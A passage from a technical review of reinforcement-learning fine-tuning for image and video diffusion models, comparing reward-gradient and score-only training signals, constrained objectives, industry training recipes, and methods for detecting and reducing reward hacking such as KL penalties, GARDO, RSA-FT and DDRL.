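Gutjahr's team tried 18 fixed weights between 0.000001 and 1,000,000. Only 0.1 and 0.5 met the limit and came close to CFO's dipole moment. The 18 runs took about 727 minutes in total, while CFO took 44. A developer who chose each weight based on earlier results could probably manage with fewer runs, so the real time saving may be smaller. But the number of possible combinations of weights grows quickly as constraints are added.

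CFO does not need a differentiable reward or constraint. The model reached a dipole moment of 8.27 debye and an average energy of −80.72 hartrees when DiffusionNFT, which uses only scores, replaced Adjoint Matching.

"Hard constraint" is a misleading name for these methods because the limit applies to the average output. In the numerical example above, half of the outputs fall below 1 even when the model meets the requirement exactly. In the chemistry experiment, only 61.4% of CFO's molecules were within the energy limit, compared with 40.6% after training on the reward alone. That may be acceptable when chemists can discard the failures, but an image generator that broke a safety rule in four out of ten outputs would be unsafe.

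Training can also damage properties that the constraint doesn't cover. The share of chemically valid molecules fell from 34% to 9% with CFO and to 4% with the reward alone. When Gutjahr's team used a learned measure of validity as the constraint instead, the predicted rate of violations fell from 53% to 39%.

*Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) updates the multipliers during sampling, so the sampler can respond to violations as they occur. Sampling-time methods can require more computation per output. In a two-dimensional test by Gutjahr and colleagues, an earlier sampling-time method, DiffOpt, needed 44 to 55 times as much computation per sample as CFO. Between 10% and 21% of DiffOpt's samples broke the constraint, compared with 8.5% of CFO's.

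## Are reward gradients accurate enough to be worth using?

When a reward is differentiable, developers can train on its gradient or on its scores alone. Supporters of gradients argue that DDPO, which uses only scores, needs more samples because it lacks gradient information. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats this argument, citing the 2023 experiments of Clark and colleagues. Supporters of scores reply that practical methods only approximate the gradient, either by computing it at a blurry one-step estimate of the final output or by dropping most of the Jacobians, and that the result can point in the wrong direction.

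Both sides have a point, but at different noise levels.

### A common loss for both kinds of method

*Reward Score Matching*, which Jeongjae Lee, Jinho Chang and colleagues released in April 2026, puts most of these methods into a single formula. Let d(x_t) = ∇log p(x_t) be the direction in which a noisy state becomes more probable fastest. (Researchers call this quantity the score, which explains the paper's title, but it has nothing to do with a reward score.) Simple algebra converts a model's velocity into d and back. The ideal model for the reward-tilted distribution satisfies

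d*(x_t) = d_ref(x_t) + ∇V(x_t)/β

Here V(x_t), the value of the noisy state, is the expected reward minus the remaining KL penalty, as in VGG-Flow. Most programs instead use the expected reward of the finished output and add the penalty separately, which is close but not identical. The target velocity is v_ref − (t/(1 − t))·∇V/β, the same form as in Adjoint Matching.

Nobody can compute ∇V exactly for a real image generator, so each method substitutes an estimate ĝ and minimises

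C(t)·‖d_θ − (d_ref + γ(t)·ĝ/β)‖² + A(t)·‖d_θ − d_old‖²

The first term trains the model towards the estimated target, and γ(t) sets how much the reward counts at each noise level. The second term limits how far the model moves from d_old, its state before the current round of updates. Lee's team shows that ReFL, DRaFT, VGG-Flow and Adjoint Matching all fit this loss. DDPO and Flow-GRPO also fit it, apart from a small approximation in how they clip their updates. DiffusionNFT is closely related but doesn't fit exactly, and the framework doesn't cover Diffusion-DPO.

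The methods therefore differ mainly in ĝ. VGG-Flow uses the gradient of the reward at the one-step clean estimate, ∇r(x̂_0), and ReFL uses a simplified version of it. Policy-gradient methods finish K rollouts from the noisy state and compute

ĝ = (1/K)·Σ_k r(x_0^(k))·z_k/s_i

where z_k is the random noise drawn at that step in rollout k, and s_i is the size of the noise. By the score-function identity, the average of this estimate is the slope of the expected reward.

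### Where each estimate goes wrong

The toy pixel from the first section illustrates both kinds of error. If the reward is x² − 0.3x, a black pixel scores 1.3, a white one 0.7 and a mid-grey one 0. At t = 0.75, the sample was 0.60 and its clean estimate was 0.26. Raising the sample makes white more likely, so the expected reward falls, with a slope of −0.12. But the reward formula rises from a grey of 0.26 towards white, so the gradient through the clean estimate is +0.09. Following this gradient therefore moves the sample towards white, the colour with the lower reward. Repeating the calculation gives the same gradient, so it doesn't correct the error.

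Reward scores can be used to estimate the slope of the reward, and the estimates are right on average. One way is to add random noise 0.1z to the sample, where z has standard deviation 1, then finish the rollout and multiply the reward by z/0.1. These products average −0.12, but a single one is typically off by about 10. Reducing the typical error to half the slope takes about 24,000 rollouts, or 2,200 if the average reward is subtracted first. Larger noise reduces the error further. Flow-GRPO's sampler adds noise of size 0.61 at this step, which is large enough that about 60 rollouts suffice.

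That noise shrinks as the image becomes clearer. In a rollout of ten equal steps, its size is 0.66 at t = 0.9 and 0.07 at t = 0.1. Because the estimate divides by the size of the noise, its variance is 81 times larger at t = 0.1. The pixel's colour is also settled by then, but the update still weights the late noise by the reward of the whole rollout. Reward gradients instead become more accurate as the rollout proceeds. Near the end, the clean estimate is almost the finished image, so its gradient is almost correct.

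The objection to gradients is therefore strongest at very noisy states, and the objection to scores at the last few steps. Differentiating through complete random rollouts would remove the bias, but it would use more memory and be less stable, as described earlier.

Lee's team measured these errors on a two-dimensional problem with three clusters of outputs, where the exact answer is known. With equal numbers of network calls, gradients based on a one-step lookahead were badly biased at high noise, while scores from complete rollouts had no bias but needed many more samples. With few samples, stopping a rollout early and scoring its clean estimate was sometimes more accurate despite its bias, because the averaging in that estimate removes some of the randomness. When the lookahead was equal, gradients usually improved faster than scores as samples were added, but this test used the full chain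 of Jacobians, which is rarely practical for image generators.

Developers already compensate for these weaknesses by giving the unreliable steps less weight. VGG-Flow multiplies its gradient by (1 − t)², which is 0.81 at t = 0.1 but 0.01 at t = 0.9, so it learns little from the reward at the steps that set an image's composition. Its second network is meant to correct the bias, but Lee and colleagues found that this network's output was negligible compared with the reward gradient. Earlier experiments did not show the problem because they mostly used aesthetic rewards, which depend less on composition.

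### Four methods redesigned

Instead of only reducing the weight of unreliable steps, Lee's team tried to improve the estimates there. It redesigned two methods of each kind:

| Original method | Training signal | Model and reward | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempFlow-GRPO | scores | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | more rollouts from the noisiest states |
| PCPO | scores | Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | four rollouts from every tenth state instead of one from each |
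| VGG-Flow | gradients | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2.1 | gradient at the finished image, more weight on noisy states |
| Residual ∇-DB | gradients | Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | gradient at the finished image, more weight on noisy states |

All four redesigns raised the reward more in the same computing time. The best-known result is for TempFlow-GRPO, a variant of Flow-GRPO that starts six new rollouts from every noisy state and compares the finished images. The redesigned version started six to ten rollouts from each of the four noisiest states and none from the rest. It raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the training compute reported for TempFlow-GRPO. Object-position accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.98.

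The saving is approximate because Lee and colleagues did not rerun TempFlow-GRPO. They read its progress from a published graph and estimated its time per update. Their timing also excludes reward computation. Results for the original method vary too. Its developers report a GenEval score of 0.97, while *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) gives 0.94 after 3,000 updates.

This experiment used only scores, because GenEval's pass/fail checks have no useful gradient. It shows that score-only training can take much less compute when rollouts are better placed, but it doesn't compare scores with gradients. The best placement also depends on the criterion. When the team trained on the aesthetic score instead, the best placement started four rollouts from the noisiest state and ten from one of the clearest, and skipped the last step.

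The redesigns of VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB are more direct evidence on whether gradients are accurate enough. The original methods take the reward gradient at an estimate of the clean image. The redesigned versions take it at the finished image and apply it unchanged to the noisy state, as SERF does. The redesigned VGG-Flow also raises the weight at t = 0.9 from 0.01 to 0.05. Both redesigned methods learned much faster with HPSv2.1 as the reward and prompts from GenEval, which tests composition. Changing the weights alone helped less. The gradient at the finished image is also biased, as noted for SERF, but in these experiments that bias did less harm than taking the gradient at an estimate.

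### Direct comparisons of scores and gradients

The most informative comparison comes from *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, by David McAllister and colleagues, because some of its experiments change only the training signal. Their own method, FDFO, generates two images from the same starting noise, with small random differences along the way. If Δx is the difference between the finished images and ΔR the difference between their rewards, it trains every step of both rollouts to move in the direction

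ΔR·Δx

FDFO's update always points from the lower-scoring image to the higher-scoring one. When the differences are small, ΔR is approximately ∇r·Δx, so the average update is close to the reward gradient, restricted to the directions in which the model's images vary. FDFO obtains this direction from reward scores alone.

McAllister's team then replaced ΔR·Δx with the true reward gradient at the finished image. In another version, the team also backpropagated that gradient through the random sampling steps. All runs trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a combination of PickScore and a vision-language model's confidence that the image matched its caption. The table shows how well images matched their prompts on OneIG-Bench, a separate benchmark.

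| Training signal | After 200 epochs | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.1 | 79.6 |
| Score differences (FDFO) | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| Reward gradient at the finished image | 81.5 | 83.7 |
| Reward gradient through the sampler | 66.7 | 68.8 |

Replacing the score differences with the true reward gradient barely changed the results, but backpropagating that gradient through the sampler made them much worse. This decline supports methods such as SERF and FlowBP that drop most or all of the Jacobians. It also weakens the original argument for direct reward backpropagation, which was that the chain rule gives the exact direction for each step.

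The test has limits. It comes from the paper that proposed FDFO, and it backpropagated through the random steps without the shortcuts that supporters of gradients now use. The measure is automatic. The gap in results between score differences and the true gradient is also small enough that another run might reverse it.

FDFO also reached a chosen reward level 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO, measured in GPU-hours, and 5 times faster than Flow-GRPO's quicker ten-step version. Some of the inefficiency that supporters of gradients attribute to training on scores is therefore specific to Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO's updates follow the random noise of each step, so much of each update has no effect on the reward.

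The leads of AlignProp and Adjoint Matching over Flow-GRPO are therefore weak evidence for reward gradients. *MEND*'s lead over DiffusionNFT is stronger evidence for them, while DanceGRPO's narrow lead over ReFL is evidence against them. Many papers, including Wang and colleagues' paper on FlowBP, compare methods of only one kind.

Human ratings of both kinds of training signal are rarer. In the evaluation by Shen's team, neither kind improved on the untrained model, and changing the reward had a far larger effect than changing the signal.

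Developers can also combine reward gradients with reward scores. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes Euphonium, which adds the gradient of a reward for noisy states to the sampler's velocity during rollouts and then trains on scores. The gradient steers the search towards promising samples, and the scores determine which of them to reinforce. On text-to-video generation, training converged 1.66 times faster.

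### What makers of released models use

Companies that release image generators have a strong incentive to use whatever works, so their technical reports offer indirect evidence. The companies have not settled on one objective, although the most recent training recipes tend to use reward scores rather than their gradients.

ByteDance's Seedream reports give few details about the loss. In *Seedream 2.0* (2025), the company says that it looked into DPO and DDPO, and that its own feedback method stood out as efficient and effective. The method used three reward models based on CLIP, for prompt matching, beauty and text. Stable training depended partly on choosing a suitable denoising step, which suggests a gradient method like ReFL. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) replaces CLIP with vision-language models, the largest with more than 20 billion parameters, and uses the probability of the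 answer "Yes" as the reward. It doesn't specify whether training used the gradient of that probability. *Seedream 4.0* (2025) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as a stage without naming the loss.

Tencent combined several approaches. According to *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the company trained its 80-billion-parameter model in five stages after pre-training and instruction tuning:

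1. Supervised fine-tuning on selected examples
2. DPO on preference pairs, to reduce distortions and visual artefacts
3. MixGRPO, a score-only method, to improve prompt matching, realism and beauty
4. SRPO, which uses reward gradients, to make images more realistic and correct faults such as oversaturation and poor skin texture
5. ReDA, an in-house method that moves the outputs towards a high-reward distribution

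Tencent thus used scores for broad improvements and gradients for late refinement of appearance. Gradients work well on nearly finished images, but SRPO trains the early part of the rollout, so this use only loosely fits their strengths.

Alibaba's recent recipe uses the scores from reward models, not their gradients. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an adapted form of GRPO with several rewards, and *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. The reward models are fine-tuned vision-language models that reason in words before giving a score from 1 to 5. They run on remote servers, and the training program receives only their scores.

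Xu's team found that training on all 40 sampling steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations, so it trained on a subset, mostly at high noise levels. The team says it chose those steps for their role in setting an image's layout. *Reward Score Matching* would also recommend them for a score-only method, because the estimates are least noisy there.

Developers may choose scores more because of practical constraints than because they doubt the gradients. *Lens* (2026), another text-to-image model, used GPT-4.1-mini to check images against a list of requirements. OpenAI doesn't release that model's weights, so outside developers can't compute its gradient. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a family of image and video models, instead used its own 7-billion-parameter judge, trained to pick the better of two images. As judges become larger and reason before answering, scores become easier to use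 than gradients, however accurate the gradients are.

### Why these recipes cannot settle the question

The reports describe complete products, and the objective is only one of many choices in each. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Image-2.0's rating in blind user votes from 1,115 to 1,193, equivalent to winning about 61% of votes against the earlier version. But Alibaba also built new reward models, selected the training prompts and weighted the rewards by category. It then trained separate models for generating and editing images and merged them in a final stage. The report doesn't include a version trained on reward gradients for comparison.

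HunyuanImage 3.0's results also don't show how much MixGRPO or SRPO contributed. More than 100 professional evaluators compared the model with other image generators on 1,000 prompts, and it beat HunyuanImage 2.1 by 14 percentage points. But the two models differ in architecture and data as well as training, and Tencent doesn't report ratings after each training stage. Even those ratings would be hard to interpret, since SRPO started from a model that the earlier stages had already improved.

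A fair test would start every method from the same model and use the same prompts and differentiable reward. The score-only methods should include FDFO and a fast method such as RAM, and the gradient-based methods should include SERF and FlowBP. Each method would need the same tuning budget and the same number of GPU-hours for training, including the time to compute rewards and their gradients. Running each method several times would show how much results vary by chance.

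The test should also use at least two rewards, one for composition and one for fine detail. The analysis by Lee's team predicts that gradients will do better on detail, while scores will be more competitive on composition. If one kind of method did better on both, noise levels would matter less than that analysis suggests.

People would then compare the images without knowing which method produced them, both after equal training time and at equal reward. About 780 independent votes per pair of methods would usually be enough to detect a 55% to 45% preference. Comparing at equal training time would show which signal is more efficient, and comparing at equal reward would show whether one of them gains its reward in ways that people like less.

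## Does following the reward gradient make reward hacking worse?

An image generator that hacks its reward may produce glaring colours, blank backgrounds or extra limbs while its training score keeps rising. Some researchers blame the reward gradient, because it shows exactly how to exploit the scorer. Others reply that training on scores alone, without the gradient, produces the same faults.

### What reward hacking looks like

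The faults depend partly on the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with different rewards. A human-preference scorer led to vivid, oversaturated images, while rewards for detectable objects or prompt matching led to plain scenes built around a single object. Every reward also led to malformed figures and objects, such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

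The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues divides these faults into over-stylised images, which come from aesthetic and preference rewards, and deformed objects, which come from prompt-matching rewards. In Hong's results, however, deformed objects appeared with all the rewards.

Janus-Pro builds an image piece by piece instead of denoising it, but diffusion models develop similar faults. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a diffusion model to draw requested words. The model spelled them correctly, but the images were noisy and had blurred backgrounds. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a video generator with two policy-gradient methods. DanceGRPO made its videos garish and over-stylised, and Flow-GRPO made them blurry and jittery.

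### Exploiting the scorer and losing variety

Researchers often use "reward hacking" for two separate failures. A generator can exploit errors in the scorer, or lose variety even when its scores are accurate.

Suppose a perfectly accurate scorer gives 0.90 to good photographs of dogs and 0.91 to good paintings of dogs. A generator that only maximises the reward will produce only paintings. A better scorer would not help, because the scores are already accurate, but a strong enough KL penalty would. With β = 0.1, the reward-tilted distribution favours paintings by a factor of only 1.1, but with β = 0.001 the factor is about 22,000.

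The opposite can also happen. A generator might draw many different dogs, all oversaturated because the scorer overrates bright colours.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, measure the two failures separately. They use prompt-matching scorers to detect "semantic collapse", where the content of images becomes unrecognisable. They compare images with one another to detect "diversity collapse", where the images become too alike.

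### Why gradients might make hacking worse

An adversarial example is an image with small changes that people hardly notice but that fool a neural network. The usual way to make one is to follow the network's gradient. Direct reward backpropagation also follows a network's gradient, in this case to raise the reward score, but it changes the generator's weights instead of the pixels of one image.

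The gradient is so effective because it gives the helpful direction for every colour value at once. Suppose that changing any one of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 image by 0.01 changes the score by only 0.000001. Changing them all by 0.01 in their helpful directions raises the score by about 0.79. If the directions are random, the score typically changes by only about 0.0009, because most of the effects cancel.

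According to Hong's paper, Yinan Zhang and colleagues, who proposed a score-only alternative in 2024, hypothesized that following the reward gradient makes ReFL and DRaFT more prone to reward hacking. Kang's experiments give this hypothesis some support. When Kang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score, ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but the images matched their prompts much less closely and were much less varied.

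### Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as a kind of adversarial attack. They argue that a scorer is least reliable where its score is sharp, meaning that a small change to the image can lower it a lot. Their method, RSA-FT, therefore replaces the reward with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the image:

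r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ smaller than ρ

Suppose an ordinary image scores 0.30 and its lowest-scoring neighbour scores 0.29. A hacked image scores 0.36, but a slight change lowers this to 0.27. The hacked image then scores higher than the ordinary one under the original reward but lower under the flattened reward. Flattening would not help with a broad bias, such as one towards bright colours, because the neighbours of a bright image are also bright.

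Finding the true minimum would take too long, so RSA-FT approximates it:

1. Generate an image and compute the reward gradient, both for the image and for the generator's weights.
2. Move the image a distance of 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. Temporarily move the generator's weights by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the reward fastest.
4. Compute the gradient again with both changes in place, and use it to update the original weights.

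The scorer's weights never change. Perturbing the generator's weights favours weights that still produce good images when changed slightly. The method needs no extra scorer, but each update takes more computation because it requires a second gradient computation.

To test the idea behind RSA-FT, Kim and Sim tracked sharpness while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT. As sharpness rose, scores from two models not used in training, PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67), tended to fall. Sharpness and the scores could both change as training continues, so these correlations don't show that sharpness caused the decline.

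They then added RSA-FT to four gradient methods, with HPSv2 as the training reward. The table gives results on the HPSv2 test prompts, with HPSv2.1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | with RSA-FT | PickScore | with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.57 | – | 20.55 | – |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
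| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

Only AlignProp shows the expected sign of hacking, a higher HPSv2.1 score and a lower PickScore than the untrained model. Its large improvement with RSA-FT is also hard to interpret, because RSA-FT raised the training score by seven points and so may have helped mainly by making training more stable. Perturbing only the image gave AlignProp an HPSv2.1 score of 30.98, and perturbing only the weights gave 31.56, so either change alone provided most of the benefit.

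The gains were small for the other methods and for newer generators. On FLUX.1-dev, RSA-FT raised DRTune's HPSv2.1 score from 29.99 to 30.25. It had mixed effects on how far the images moved from the original model's. The FID between the two sets fell from 76 to 49 with ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 with DRTune.

### Training on scores alone also leads to hacking

He and colleagues trained their text-drawing model without a reward gradient. Without a KL penalty, its text accuracy rose from 58% to 93%, but its score from HPSv3, which it had not trained on, fell from 9.70 to 8.11, and a measure of variety fell from 21.8 to 18.2. In Kang's aesthetic-score experiment, DDPO, which uses only reward scores, lost variety quickly even though it never reached the aesthetic scores of the gradient methods.

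People noticed the decline too. Ye and colleagues asked voters to compare videos from the original Cosmos2.5 model with videos from trained versions, without revealing which was which. Three versions trained with DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO won 4% to 8% of comparisons against the original, lost 32% to 84%, and tied the rest.

Some causes of hacking are specific to score-only methods. Liu and colleagues describe research on Flow-GRPO that found that the probability ratios in its updates drift below 1. This stops clipping from limiting each update properly, because clipping relies on the ratios staying centred on 1. Another paper in the survey attributes hacking to the noise that these methods add during sampling, because a scorer can wrongly treat leftover noise as fine texture.

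There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar results. If both kinds of method use the same sampler and unbiased estimates, their average updates are identical, because both follow the gradient of the same average reward. Score-only updates are noisier and usually take longer to find a finely coordinated pixel pattern. That delay gives some protection, but stopping a gradient method earlier would too. Score-only methods can also easily find broad flaws by trial, such as a scorer's bias towards saturated colours.

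How a method uses the gradient also affects reward hacking. SERF and DRaFT-LV both follow reward gradients, but at nearly equal PickScores, SERF's images were more varied and closer to the base model's.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Early stopping depends on someone noticing when quality begins to fall. A KL penalty instead assumes that drift from the reference model is a sign that training has gone wrong. It works with either kind of training signal. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), for example, reports that an adaptive KL penalty reduced the number of white backgrounds in DiffusionNFT's images while keeping its reward high. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) adds a KL penalty over several sampling steps to stabilise reward-guided training of a video model.

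The penalty usually slows learning. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward for 2,000 updates. The table also includes their own method, GARDO.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The penalised run also computed advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, but that change alone had little effect. The KL penalty kept image quality and variety high, but the model learned less of the task. *Flow-GRPO* reached a GenEval score of 95% with a KL penalty after more updates, so the penalty may mostly slow learning. *iADD* (2026) also found that a KL penalty reduced hacking but did not match the paper's own method, which has no such penalty.

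KL penalties can also fail while the measured divergence stays stable. This happened when Ye and colleagues used a very strong penalty, and noise textures appeared in the videos. They attribute the failure to comparing the two models at noisy states that the trained model reaches, which may be unlike anything in the reference model's training data. The reference model's predictions there are unreliable, so agreeing with them doesn't guarantee a natural video.

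### Mixing in the ordinary training loss

Ye's method, data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), keeps training on ordinary data while it pursues the reward. Its loss for each step is

‖ε_θ(x̃_t) − ε‖² − A·log p_θ(x_(i−1) | x_i)

The first term is the usual denoising loss on a stored example with added noise. The second is a policy gradient, where A is the advantage of a new rollout. The stored examples can be real videos or videos the reference model generated before training. DDRL doesn't need to keep the reference model in memory. ReFL had already combined an image reward with the pre-training loss, though it used reward gradients.

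The denoising loss corresponds to a KL divergence averaged over the stored data instead of the model's own outputs, so the model can't lower the loss by moving to unfamiliar states. In theory, the ideal model is still a reward-tilted distribution, but the reward tilts the data distribution instead of the reference model's. The proof assumes an exponential transformation of the reward that the code leaves out, so it doesn't fully cover the experiments.

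This divergence also penalizes a model more for missing examples than for adding bad ones. If a tenth of the model's outputs became artefacts and the rest kept the right proportions, the divergence would rise by only −log 0.9, or about 0.11. DDRL therefore still depends on the reward to discourage artefacts.

Ye and colleagues tested DDRL with more than a million GPU-hours of experiments and ten thousand human votes. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos2.5 model with VideoAlign as the reward. "Vote margin" is the percentage of comparisons a model won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost.

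| Training | Reward, text to video | Vote margin | Reward, image to video | Vote margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.408 | −22.9 | 0.079 | −4.2 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 | 0.254 | −6.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 | 0.069 | −13.0 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | 0 | 0.177 | 0 |

DanceGRPO earned the highest reward on both tasks, but voters preferred DDRL. Flow-GRPO barely changed the reward for text to video, yet it did better in votes against DDRL than the untrained model did. In both cases, the reward predicted the votes poorly. All the trained models in this table used only scores, so DDRL's advantage came from its regularization and not from a different training signal.

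### Penalising only doubtful scores

GARDO assumes that most high scores are deserved, so it applies the KL penalty only to the most doubtful 10% or so of images. It measures doubt by comparing the training scorer with two others:

doubt = win rate on the training reward − average win rate on the other scorers

An image's win rate is the share of the batch that it beats. If an image beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 40% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward, its doubt is 0.95 minus the average of the other two win rates, or 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The training program penalises such an image but not most others.

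GARDO also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the trained model from time to time. To preserve variety, it multiplies the advantage of each good image by its distance from the most similar image in the group. Bad images don't receive this bonus, so the model can't get it just by generating something strange.

In the GenEval results, GARDO matched the score of unpenalised training and avoided most of the damage that training caused, though its HPSv3 score was still slightly below the untrained model's. He and colleagues also report the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen measures, but GARDO uses those two scorers to choose which images to penalise, so HPSv3 is a fairer test.

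Penalising fewer images also made it easier for the model to learn new skills. After training with GARDO on prompts for one to nine objects, the model correctly drew ten objects 38% of the time, up from 1% before training. With a KL penalty on every image, the rate was 9% or 27%, depending on the penalty's strength. GARDO can still miss an error that all three scorers share.

### Matching proportions among rollouts

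In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call reward maximisation itself the root cause of reward hacking. Their argument applies much better to loss of variety than to a faulty scorer.

TMPO generates 27 rollouts that branch from the same starting point. It gives each a target share q_i, proportional to exp(βR_i), where R_i is the reward and a larger β favours high rewards more strongly. It then compares q_i with p_i, the rollout's current probability divided by the total for the group. The advantage is

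A_i = log q_i − log p_i

Suppose three rollouts have equal rewards, but the model gives them shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. GRPO would get no training signal from this group because all the rewards equal the average. TMPO's target is an equal share for each rollout, so the advantages are −0.59, 0.11 and 1.20, and training makes the rarest rollout more likely.

Training FLUX.1-dev with PickScore as the reward raised its score from 22.60 to 24.28 with TMPO and to 24.21 with Flow-GRPO. The variety measure rose from 0.214 to 0.252 with TMPO and fell to 0.209 with Flow-GRPO. TMPO also took 68 seconds per update instead of 109, partly because its rollouts share their early steps.

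The target shares depend only on the reward, so TMPO will reproduce the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model scores an artefact too highly, the artefact's target share is also too high. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the target depends on the reward model.

### Using gradients with a soft Q-function

Kang's method, SQDF, keeps the reward gradient but combines it with a KL penalty at each step. A soft Q-function estimates how much reward the model can still expect after a denoising step, minus the remaining KL penalty. SQDF approximates it by jumping to a clean image and scoring that. The loss is

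−γ^(i−1)·r(x̂_0) + β·KL(trained step ‖ reference step)

Here x̂_0 is the predicted clean image after step i, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of noisy steps, where predictions are least reliable. With γ = 0.9, for example, the noisiest of 50 steps gets 0.6% of the weight of the last one.

SQDF predicts the clean image with a consistency model, which is trained to jump to a clean image from any noise level. The gradient passes through only this jump and one denoising step, so SQDF avoids the long chain of Jacobians. It also stores earlier rollouts and trains on them again, which helps preserve variety.

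In one experiment, Kang and colleagues treated the aesthetic score as a black box and limited how often each method could query it. SQDF and an earlier gradient method, SEIKO, trained a differentiable substitute for the score and followed its gradient. A third method used a policy gradient with a KL penalty. SQDF and SEIKO each had two versions, and the table shows the one that uses an ensemble to estimate the substitute's uncertainty.

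| Method | Training signal | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with KL | scores | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO | gradients | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | gradients | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SEIKO's low ImageReward score and poor variety fit the argument that gradients encourage hacking, but SQDF also followed gradients and did best on every measure. The score-only method gained much less reward and still matched prompts badly. The averages cover only three training runs, and the policy gradient's ImageReward score varied widely between them, but the gap between SEIKO and SQDF is too large to blame hacking on gradients alone.

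### Training on several scorers at once

Adding scorers helps if their errors differ. When Hong and colleagues combined a preference scorer with an object detector, the other measures declined less. The images were still oversaturated and malformed, and neither scorer measured whether objects had a plausible shape.

They therefore built ArtifactReward, which asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. About 200 example images were enough to refine the question. On the larger version of Janus-Pro, training on the preference scorer alone lowered a realism score from 0.55 to 0.47, while adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. The aesthetic score fell from 0.65 to 0.58, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. GPT-4o gave these scores, so they don't directly measure human preferences.

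A combined reward can also set a minimum standard of quality. *DiffusionRVGE* (2026) trained a model to draw text with such a reward and reached 97% accuracy, compared with 98% when the reward was text accuracy alone. The sample images kept their scenes. Combining rewards can slow learning, as He and colleagues found when they trained on a weighted sum of text accuracy, the aesthetic score and ImageReward.

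### Whether other scorers can detect hacking

Most of these papers test for reward hacking with held-out scorers, which the model did not train on. If the held-out scores fall while the training score rises, something has probably gone wrong. If both rise, the images may still be worse, because the scorers can miss the same flaws. HPSv2 and PickScore, for example, are both versions of CLIP trained on human choices between generated images.

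Hong and colleagues tested this directly with 202 pairs of images. Each pair had one image with visible artefacts and one without, both for the same prompt. The table shows how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%.

| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 53% |
| Object detector (Grounding DINO) | 58% |
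| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

HPSv2 performed close to chance, and the aesthetic score was higher for the damaged image more often than not. A rise in either score is therefore little evidence that a model has avoided artefacts. ArtifactReward did best, but it was built for this task.

Human evaluations are better evidence if they include the original model and enough raters. Kim and Sim supported their RSA-FT results with 17 raters, but say the study was too small for firm conclusions. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) had eight raters compare three models trained on PickScore in a blind test. The raters chose the paper's own method 51% of the time, GRPO-Guard 29% and DiffusionNFT 19%. The test omitted the original model, so all three could have been worse than it.

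The evaluation by Shen's team, described earlier, comes closest to directly testing whether gradients make hacking worse. ReFL and DRaFT-LV, which follow the reward gradient, ended with nearly the same HPSv2.1 scores as DanceGRPO, which uses only the reward score. Raters called slightly more images excellent from DRaFT-LV than from DanceGRPO, and slightly fewer from ReFL. The evaluation therefore gives no sign that following the gradient made hacking worse.

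## Do differentiable objectives carry over to text?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from images and video, where every pixel value can change by a tiny amount. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with nothing halfway between two tokens. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right. Diffusion language models instead produce many tokens together over several passes. Researchers have tried to train some of these models with reward gradients, as they do with image generators.

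### How diffusion language models write

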